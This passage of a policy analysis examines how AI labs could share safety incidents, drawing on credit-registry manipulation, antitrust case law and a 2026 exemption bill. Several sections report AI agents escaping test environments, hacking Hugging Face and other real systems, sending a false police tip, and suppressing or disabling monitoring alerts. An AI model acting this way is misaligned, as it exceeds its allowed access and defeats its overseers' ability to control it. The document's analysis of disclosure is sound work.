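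Argentine banks provide evidence of misreporting. Since 1991, Argentina's central bank has run a public credit registry, to which banks report a rating for each borrower from 1 (safest) to 5. Missed payments largely determine ratings of 3 and worse, but banks use their judgment to choose between 1 and 2. Before 1998, the central bank showed other lenders only the ratings of borrowers who owed more than $200,000 or were in default. In April 1998 it announced that it would release the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, and it did so in July.

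For three months, banks knew that rivals would soon see these ratings but could not yet learn from the ratings rivals had given. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) used this gap, comparing borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000 with those who owed $200,000 to $250,000, whose ratings were already public.

| Newly exposed borrowers | What banks did | Rate before the announcement | Extra rate in the three months |
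|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rated 1, with a single lender | Downgraded them to 2 | 1.1% | 3 points |
| Rated 2, with several lenders | Upgraded them to 1 | 16% | 8.9 points |

Banks made good customers look worse so rivals would not try to win them. They made weak customers look better because a poor rating might lead other lenders to pull out, pushing the borrower into default and endangering every lender's loans.

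Honest updating does not easily explain this pattern. The extra downgrades came from local banks, which have the most private knowledge of their customers to protect. These downgrades were more common where borrowers could easily move to another bank, and they stopped once the ratings were public. Downgrades to 3 or worse, over which banks had less control, did not become more common. The ratings also became worse at predicting default, whereas an honest review should have improved them. But the newly exposed group had only 389 borrowers, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

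The registry still helped outsiders. Foreign banks, which knew little about small Argentine firms, increased their share of lending to newly exposed single-lender borrowers from 16% to 18%. But borrowers whose banks had downgraded them in the three months before release became more dependent on local banks, so the manipulation protected part of the incumbents' advantage.

Labs' reports contain a similar mixture of facts and judgments. A lab would find it hard to falsify the date its agent broke into another company, because that company has its own records. It has far more freedom to decide whether an event was an incident or a near miss, how severe it was, and whether the model or a careless employee caused it. Labs could also share both of the banks' motives. A lab might play down how well a safety method works so that rivals don't copy it, or play down a flaw so that its customers don't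 all leave at once.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

The incidents of 2026 show what labs disclosed about serious events. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

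| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents try to leave OpenAI's test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its own logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its AI was responsible |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

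It is less clear when OpenAI knew. The dates for its log search come from Rescana, a security company, which is a weak source for another firm's internal investigation. According to Smith, a security analyst, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters reported that OpenAI linked its agent to the attack only several days afterwards. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. OpenAI said in its announcement that its security team had noticed unusual activity internally, without saying when.

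Hugging Face then published more detail than OpenAI did. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report once it had completed a review with outside advisers. Five days later, a second Fortune (2026) article reported that Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had contributed to Hugging Face's report. Hugging Face also had a stronger motive to publish quickly, because it needed to reassure its users and someone else was to blame.

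Later investigation changed the early account. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), relying on Hugging Face's analysis, described two agents that carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions. In August the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The counts may differ because the newspaper counted the two models involved, while METR counted the many copies of them. Even so, a lab that read only the early account could have badly misjudged what it had to defend against.

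OpenAI's disclosure was therefore quick by some standards, coming eight days after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. But it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident that nobody else knew about, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was analysing it. In Dye's terms, OpenAI could no longer pass as a lab with nothing to report.

### What Anthropic disclosed

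Anthropic's disclosures are more informative on this point, because some of them concerned events that had drawn no public attention. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident, so Anthropic was not the only source of information about its models.

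On 9 October, Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

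| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Claude break-ins | Claude's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who told the public first | The victim | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time from event to public disclosure | 3 days (victim), 8 days (OpenAI) | Varied, with disclosures over six weeks | 10 to 14 weeks |
| What the lab published | A short announcement, then technical and independent reports | An assessment of four incidents | An account within a wider review |
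| Consequence | A lawsuit by California | Anthropic examined the models' behaviour for signs of misalignment | Criticism from the police |

Anthropic evidently disclosed at least some of what it could have hidden, but its first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted it. Once one leading lab had admitted that its agents could escape a test, customers and regulators had reason to ask whether the others had checked. Silence becomes suspicious if almost every lab has looked for such incidents, as it does when 90 of the 100 labs in Dye's example have run the test. OpenAI's disclosure could also have led Anthropic to search its records and find events it had missed.

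The long delay over the police tip may reflect a failure to detect the event rather than a strategic choice. The complaint was about detection as well as reporting, and a lab can't share an incident it hasn't noticed. A pool may therefore lack important incidents even if all its members are honest.

### Liability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and later called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state sued in San Francisco on 16 November (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), arguing that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. Boone says Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them.

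Other states had also taken an interest. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that argues the break-in shows OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

The California suit shows why a lab's lawyers might advise silence. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other labs could use both findings to make their systems safer, but the findings may also help show in court that OpenAI knew of the danger.

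However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency" and says its promises about safety are deceptive. A lab that hides an incident therefore risks a different charge, that of deception. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a lab $10 million, while hiding it costs $50 million if the truth comes out. Hiding it then costs less on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A break-in leaves a victim with records, so discovery is likely. For a near miss inside the lab's own network, the chance may be well below 20%, unless an employee reports it.

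The suit could raise the cost of both disclosing and hiding. If disclosing rises to $20 million and hiding to $100 million, the threshold stays at 20% and the lab's decision doesn't change. Whether the case encourages openness depends on which cost rises proportionally more, and that may depend on how much weight the court gives to OpenAI's own reports.

OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, and said it would continue to share information with the attorney general's office. If the court treats such reports as evidence of good faith, other labs will have a reason to publish their own.

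A 2015 US law already protects companies from liability when they share cyber-threat information under its procedures. A stopgap measure keeps that protection in force only until 11 December, so banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their lobbying suggests that liability matters to firms that share. But the government's exchange fell from 304 participants to 88 while the protection was in force, so it was not enough to keep them.

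The act may also fit AI incidents poorly. It covers, for example, methods of defeating security controls, which could include some jailbreaks, but an explanation of why an agent ignored its instructions is less obviously a cyber-threat indicator. And protection for sharing a report would not by itself stop a state from suing over the break-in the report describes.

### Reputation, rivalry and the case for caution

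Reputation gives labs another reason to keep quiet. Gordon and colleagues cite a study that found statistically significant falls in companies' market value after some security breaches. They add that members of sharing organisations often worry about their reputation and about giving other members a competitive advantage. But a lab can also damage its reputation by saying too little. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune reported that executives wanted to know how the agent had justified its behaviour, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions.

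There is less evidence that rivalry shaped these disclosures. It could have, because a full account of the attack would show competitors what OpenAI's models could do, including one that the Washington Examiner reported was unreleased and stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI revealed its models' part in the attack within days and later published technical reports, which suggests it did not strongly fear informing rivals. Rivalry probably matters more for findings that labs can share or withhold without outsiders noticing, such as a new capability or an efficient safety method.

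Labs also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. The agents had found an unknown vulnerability, and publishing the details before engineers fixed it would have helped criminals exploit it. A lab that describes an incident too early may also get the facts wrong. OpenAI said it wanted to complete its review before publishing its findings, and the difference between the July and August accounts gives that argument some support.

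These reasons justify withholding some details more than others. Security is a good reason to withhold the code an agent used, at least until the affected companies have repaired their systems. But it hardly justifies withholding the date a lab first noticed the attack, which would be useless to an attacker. That date could be very useful in court, because it would show how long the lab waited to warn the victim.

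OpenAI's July announcement left out the date, among other details. The company may not have established the timeline by then, so the omission doesn't prove that it was trying to limit its liability. But if a lab has finished its review and still leaves out dates, the number of systems affected and the failure of its own monitors, fear of helping attackers is an unlikely explanation.

The same legal risk is more serious for a small lab. A $50 million penalty would be 0.25% of a $20 billion budget, but two and a half times the budget of a $20 million start-up. A start-up might therefore hide an incident that a leading lab would report, or stay out of a pool that requires reporting, even though the start-up has more to learn from the other labs.

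## When does a safety pool become a closed club or a cartel?

A start-up may stay out of a pool because it fears a lawsuit, or because the members won't admit it. Members could shut out every start-up even if the pool held only jailbreaks. Antitrust law, which limits how far firms may restrict competition, gives courts some power over such refusals. It also covers two other harms. Members may learn each other's commercial plans, such as release dates, and compete less hard as a result, which could happen even in a pool open to every lab. They may also go beyond sharing data and agree to sell less or release products later.

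### The credit register that Europe's judges allowed

In 1998 a Spanish company, Asnef-Equifax, asked Spain's competition authorities to approve a register of borrowers' repayment records. The authorities approved it on condition that all lenders could use it on equal terms and that it didn't show which bank had made which loan. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the decision, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how European competition law applied.

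In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the judges ruled that a shared credit register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, users can't identify the lenders, and the terms of access don't discriminate "in law or in fact". Like Pagano and Jappelli, they reasoned that a register helps borrowers switch and new lenders enter, but they added that a closed one could make entry harder. In a concentrated market, the data might reveal each lender's position and strategy, which would help lenders collude.

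If a register fails one of these conditions, a court has to examine its actual effects and may still allow it if the benefits outweigh the harm. Borrowers have to gain as a group, even if some are refused loans they would otherwise have received.

The Frontier Model Forum would probably have trouble meeting the condition on concentration. The judges set no numerical limit, but US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Six equal firms would score 1,667 and three equal firms 3,333. A market limited to frontier models would therefore very likely exceed 1,800, though a wider one that included cheap open-weight models might not.

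Anonymity is also harder to preserve for labs than for banks. A credit register can hide the bank's identity because the record describes the borrower. Similarly, a pool can hide which lab reported a hostile user. But a report about a lab's own model describes the lab. Even if the Forum removed the lab's name, each of the other five members could rule itself out, leaving five candidates among the six, and the wording of the model's answers might reveal which lab it was.

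The Forum's access rules look neutral but exclude some firms in practice. At its founding, the Forum required members to develop and deploy frontier models as it defined them, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. A start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model can't meet the first requirement. The phrase "in law or in fact" in the European ruling covers this kind of exclusion. The Forum could answer that such a firm has few findings to contribute, but Spain's register had to admit all lenders, including new ones with few records.

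The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised that the new body would benefit the whole AI ecosystem, including firms outside the Forum, partly through a public library of solutions. Membership matters less as the Forum publishes more of its findings.

### The news agency that shut out rivals

The leading American case on exclusion also concerned a pool of information, the Associated Press, a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Its by-laws stopped members from selling their own news to outsiders and let each member obstruct a direct competitor's application. If the member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10% of the regular fees that its competitors in the agency had paid since October 1900. The Chicago Sun, a new paper competing with the Chicago Tribune, applied and failed to get in.

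The Supreme Court struck down these rules in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The justices objected to a plan by which competitors jointly reduced another firm's opportunities. The agency pointed out that outsiders could buy news from other services, but the Court did not require proof that the agency's own service was indispensable. Under the remedy, the agency could still set conditions for membership, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

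The Supreme Court later made such cases harder to win. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), an office-supply shop sued a buying cooperative that had expelled it. The Court did not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because the shop had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete.

A start-up suing the Forum's members would probably have to show the same. In the earlier example of two leaders sharing only with each other, the closed pool added $18 million to an entrant's costs. That is under 2% of a $1 billion training run, so a court might doubt that a frontier lab needs the pool to compete. But it is 90% of a $20 million budget for adapting an open-weight model, so the start-up's case would be much stronger if the court treated such products as a separate market.

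Unlike the news agency's by-laws, the Forum's published criteria also don't let a member veto its own competitor's application or set a higher entry fee for applicants that compete with members. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their own findings, so the Forum evidently doesn't forbid members to share these with outsiders. But "strong commitment to safety" is vague enough that members could use it to hide a commercial objection. Just Security doesn't say whether any of the firms outside the Forum applied to join, and a lab that had never applied would have a weaker case than the Chicago Sun.

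### From sharing to holding back

A pool can weaken competition among its members even if they never discuss prices or make an agreement. Suppose a lab sells access to its model for $200 million a month and plans to cut prices by 10% in March, when it expects a rival to release a better one. In February the rival reports to the pool, for legitimate safety reasons, that its new model keeps escaping from test environments. The lab concludes that the release will slip to June and postpones the price cut until then. Its customers pay $60 million more over those three months.

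A pool could limit this by delaying some reports until after a model's release, or by passing them only to safety staff. But delay makes a warning less useful, and a small lab may not have safety staff who are separate from the people who set its prices.

The most serious harm comes when rivals agree to hold something back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies had shared patents and technical information through their trade association. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new equipment only on a common date. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

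European carmakers did something similar 40 years later. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had reached the agreement through regular technical meetings, although the Commission accepted that some of their cooperation there, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, was lawful.

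AI labs could likewise turn shared safety research into an agreement on how much safety is enough. In the earlier example, two leaders that pool their findings can each make 90 repairs instead of 72. If they agreed that neither would make more than 72, they would save money and neither would lose customers to the other. Entrants would have a lower standard to match, but the leaders' customers would get less safety than competition would have given them.

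An agreement to delay a dangerous model is different, because it could make the public safer. American courts still give little weight to that safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that question to Congress.

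### What US law allows now

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which first requires the challenger to show harm to competition, often by proving that the firms have market power. The firms can then offer a justification, such as a better product, and the challenger can reply that the firms could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

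Courts normally judge information exchange under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as major considerations, much as the European judges did later. An exchange of jailbreaks should do fairly well under this rule even in a concentrated industry, because it improves the products and reveals little about prices.

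The closest precedent for sharing records of hostile users is a 1925 Supreme Court case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*. Cement makers let builders reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and when the market price rose, some builders claimed more than the job needed. The makers began sharing details of these contracts, along with lists of customers who paid late. The Court allowed both exchanges because sellers may protect themselves against fraud and the makers had not agreed on how to treat the customers on the lists. Labs that compare signs of abuse are in a similar position if each decides separately whom to block, but agreeing to block the same customer would bring them closer to a boycott.

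The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in late 2024. According to Just Security, the withdrawal increased uncertainty. However, the guidelines' general safety zone covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. A group of start-ups might have qualified, but a pool containing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably would not have. The withdrawal may therefore have reduced legal certainty more for small labs than for the Forum.

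Labs can still ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security says this often takes months. They can also notify the authorities of a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages if a court later rules against them. Just Security considers notification unsuitable for fast, informal contact between researchers. Notification should work better for a standing pool with a written agreement.

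Congress has already addressed a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some firms were reluctant to exchange threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, so the agencies announced that the law did not prevent legitimate sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then made this protection part of federal law. Just Security says the act made the law much clearer, though it may not have greatly changed what firms were allowed to do. The protection will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and it may not cover many AI incidents.

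### The 2026 bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would extend this approach to AI. The bill lists six risks on which companies could cooperate. The examples in the table are invented, and courts might judge them differently.

| Covered risk | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
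|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or misuses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Signs of a large distillation campaign from China | Signs of a campaign by a French start-up |
| AI substantially helps someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen | A jailbreak that produces insults |
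| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | An agent that shuts down part of a power grid | An agent that deletes a small shop's records |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or stop it | An agent that disables its monitor | A model that flatters its users |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers | A test in which a model trains a successor that evades control | A tool that helps engineers write code faster |
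| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or serves one of the four countries | A flaw that lets an intruder copy a dangerous model | A flaw that reveals customers' shopping habits |

The bill therefore doesn't cover many everyday failures, including some that matter most to a bank choosing an assistant. Labs could still share reports about these failures, but only under antitrust law's ordinary rule of reason.

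The last category could also affect entrants. The bill counts systematically querying a model to copy its abilities as unauthorised access, whoever does it. If the copy created a substantial risk, such as help with biological weapons, leading labs might be able to share warnings about an American start-up as well as a Chinese lab.

The bill would create two exemptions. One covers companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance can include software, hardware, data and staff, so it could include evaluation suites. The other covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, training or even testing of AI.

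In both cases, the companies' exclusive purpose must be to reduce or counter a covered risk, though the bill's definition of "exclusive" lets an "insubstantial part" of the action have another aim. Because the exemption depends on purpose rather than effect, a lab that uses a rival's warning to repair its model could keep it even if the repair also won the lab a contract, as long as winning contracts was not a substantial part of its aim.

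The sharing exemption does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The bill does not apply this list to joint delays, although an agreement to delay a model in order to raise prices would still fail the test of purpose. The difference matters in mixed cases, such as if three leading labs delayed their own models for safety and also limited a smaller rival's use of them.

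Under the bill, a company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" on other uses. The Forum's agreement also limits use, but a member that broke the bill's limits could lose its protection in court. Controls would cost a small lab relatively more, especially if the same few engineers handle both safety and product design.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This discourages abuse, but the company must still pay to defend itself, which start-ups can least afford.

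*Notice to the Justice Department.* Under the bill, companies must notify the department's antitrust division in writing before a joint delay, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. Companies planning a large merger, by contrast, usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the authorities. Companies that only share information don't have to give notice. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, suggests broader oversight by saying that notice must come before "any coordinated action".

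The government also could not release the notices to the public and could use them only to decide whether to seek a court order. A start-up that depends on a delayed model might therefore not learn that its suppliers had agreed to the delay. It could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but would have trouble finding the evidence.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their defence or if the arrangement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Harm to competition alone would not justify an order. If three leading companies delayed their models in good faith and reduced the risk of a cyberattack, the exemption would protect them even if the delay drove a smaller firm out of business.

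The bill would protect companies of any size that share, so a few start-ups could form a pool of their own. But the bill gives nobody a right to join an existing pool, so two leaders could share everything with each other and exclude an entrant. The entrant could still bring the kind of antitrust claim that succeeded against the Associated Press, because the bill does not protect boycotts by companies that share information.

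The bill had not become law by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption. Its supporters had also tried a quicker route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier in the year. The headline uses the word "sought", so the exemption had probably been dropped by then.

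### The case for an exemption

The sponsors say in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. They emphasise Chinese distillation, but their supporters have broader aims. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This may be the bill's best prospect of reducing strategic withholding, but a lab could still stay silent for fear of a suit such as California's against OpenAI, because the bill does not protect against claims outside antitrust law.

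Of the Forum's six members, Banks quotes only Google as a supporter. Google's head of government affairs, John Connell, welcomed the chance to work with other companies on standards and benchmarks as well as threats. The bill contains no mention of standards, so Google appears to read it broadly.

The Law Reform Institute drafted its own proposal in 2025 and later advised the sponsors. Writing in Just Security, its contributors argue that researchers need to contact their counterparts quickly, but that company lawyers can't approve this because whether it is legal depends on the facts of each case. They quote a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse" legal teams would block most contact between ordinary employees. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may find the uncertainty even harder to manage.

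The contributors would welcome new guidance from the agencies but don't think it is enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Private plaintiffs in federal antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so a company might remain cautious even if the government promised not to sue. The contributors also give an example in which several labs each want to delay a new model so the government has more than 30 days to test it. Each might refuse to wait alone for fear of losing customers, and an agreement to wait together could break the law.

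The argument that antitrust law deters cooperation is stronger for joint action than for sharing information. Six companies signed the Forum's agreement without an antitrust exemption, so the law has not prevented all sharing. But the Forum's director told Congress that members had not even discussed how to counter distillation. The companies also have an interest in blaming the law for silence that rivalry or fear of bad publicity might explain.

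### The case against

Critics have focused on agreements to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development and for permission to coordinate the slowdown with rivals. Days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

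The short lag of the best open-weight model shows why the combination worries him. If the leaders agreed to delay their next models for three months and Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight model, kept its usual pace, it could roughly catch up with the models they already sell. A joint delay alone would therefore tend to help followers, although the leaders might keep improving their models in private. The leaders would be much safer from competition if a regulation made the followers wait too.

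Other officials seem to share his suspicion. The companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of concentrated corporate power have reached a similar view. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse". But they don't reject safety talks between labs, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership.

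Antitrust experts are divided about guidance but mostly oppose an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of them whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. The most common answer was that an exemption is unnecessary but guidance would help. One expert recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they don't put safety first.

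In a further reply, the expert cited the engineers' case and doubted that courts or agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all. The expert also feared that if they did, they would have to consider other social goals too. The expert still preferred guidance to legislation, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But if courts and agencies may not weigh safety against competition, guidance could not make a joint delay lawful, and labs that wanted one would need an act of Congress.

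The Chamber did not say how many experts replied, and it published their answers without names. It also asked only about slowing or coordinating releases. The replies are therefore weak evidence against the half of the bill that protects sharing. Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass acknowledges that sharing between rivals can harm competition, but she supports the bill because she thinks its exemption minimises that danger.

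Smaller labs object to who would be in charge. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be responsible for ensuring that AI is safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). He was responding to the leading labs' plans to regulate themselves, not to the bill, which would also protect Cohere if it shared warnings with other labs. But that protection would do little for a lab that had no other labs to share with.

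Congress could separate the exemption for sharing from the one for joint delay. Most of the criticism is about joint delay, and the sponsors' comparison with the 2015 act supports only sharing. A bill limited to sharing would address most of the objections from Ferguson and the Chamber's experts, but it still wouldn't help a lab outside the pool.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could affect entrants more directly than the Forum does. The three labs had been discussing it before Amodei's public call, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way. The Information reported in late September that the body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could launch as early as the end of the year.

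The labs originally wanted federal oversight. 李 relays a report that a draft White House order on a public-private regulator stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Such encouragement would not protect them in court. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials knew of it and tacitly approved.

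The new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners haven't settled whether it should also run tests itself, partly because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing. They are considering well-known candidates to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but haven't yet approached all of them.

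Membership is also undecided. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but they could come under the standards later if their models reach capability benchmarks that the body itself would set. Some in the industry fear that open-weight developers will have to meet rules they had little chance to shape. A small lab might be glad to be left out of the early assessments, unless customers come to treat being assessed as proof of safety.

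American courts have dealt with standards of this kind. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company said a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas suppliers then refused to serve customers who bought it. The Supreme Court allowed the company to sue. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on whether a model electrical code should permit plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the standards association and attend its meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability.

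A strict safety standard would not be illegal just because an entrant fails it. The legal risk arises when competitors choose the test, judge the results and persuade customers or suppliers to reject products that fail. The planned body would face less of this risk if independent people wrote its tests and buyers remained free to choose an uncertified model.

The labs have modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. But Stan notes that they have not set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA also has a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve most of its rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA refuses to admit. Under the current plan, a start-up that the labs' body treated unfairly would have no such regulator to turn to, and might have to bring an antitrust suit against three of the richest companies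 in the industry.

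## Which rules keep sharing informative and open to entrants?

Antitrust law can stop a pool from shutting out rivals, but a start-up might run out of money before it won such a case. Its access therefore depends mainly on the rules that the pool's members adopt at the start. The same rules determine whether members contribute useful information, and a rule that encourages contributions can also keep entrants out.

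### Must a lab contribute before it can read?

The conflict is clearest with a strict reciprocity rule, because an entrant has little to offer. In the earlier example, the leader knew 70 types of failure that the entrant didn't, while the entrant knew only 10 that the leader didn't. If the pool exchanges findings one for one, the entrant can trade its 10 for 10 of the leader's, but it can't get the other 60. A lab without a launched product has no customer incidents to offer. Open access would give the entrant all 70, but then the leader could read the entrant's findings without sharing its own.

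Credit bureaus mostly avoid this problem by asking each lender for all its data instead of a fixed amount. A lender with five contracts could join PayNet by sharing all five. A pool of AI labs would have more trouble enforcing this rule. A bureau has some chance of noticing a missing loan, because the borrower and other lenders may know about it, but a red-team finding may exist only in one lab's files.

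A pool could also let labs pay for access instead of contributing data. American Express once refused to share its customers' records with US credit bureaus, but Jappelli and Pagano report that the bureaus kept selling it credit reports because it bought so many. It later began to contribute. A start-up would not have that bargaining power, so the pool would need to publish its price.

In their survey, Jappelli and Pagano suggest that firms that take more data than they supply should compensate those that supply more. Suppose each lab pays the supplier $100,000 for every type of failure it learns about. The entrant pays the leader $7 million for 70 types that would have cost $70 million to find. The leader pays the entrant $1 million for 10, so it gains $6 million overall and has a reason to keep contributing.

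However, $7 million is over a third of a $20 million start-up's budget, so the pool might have to let small labs pay later out of revenue. A price per finding also gives labs a reason to split one flaw into 10 reports. The pool could reduce this splitting by grouping similar flaws and paying only when a finding works against the buyer's model.

### Scaling the burden to size

Running the pool also costs money. If six members split a $12 million annual cost equally, the start-up pays $2 million, or 10% of its budget. If they pay in proportion to their budgets, and the other five each have $20 billion, the start-up pays about $2,400.

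The pool can also scale each lab's work to its size. It might ask each lab for one full-time employee per million users to prepare reports, so a leader with 10 million users would supply 10 people and an entrant with 100,000 would supply a tenth of one person's time. An entrant could do this without a stock of findings, although time spent on reports doesn't guarantee their quality. Leaders that pay most of the costs may expect most of the votes, so the pool should keep voting rights separate from payments.

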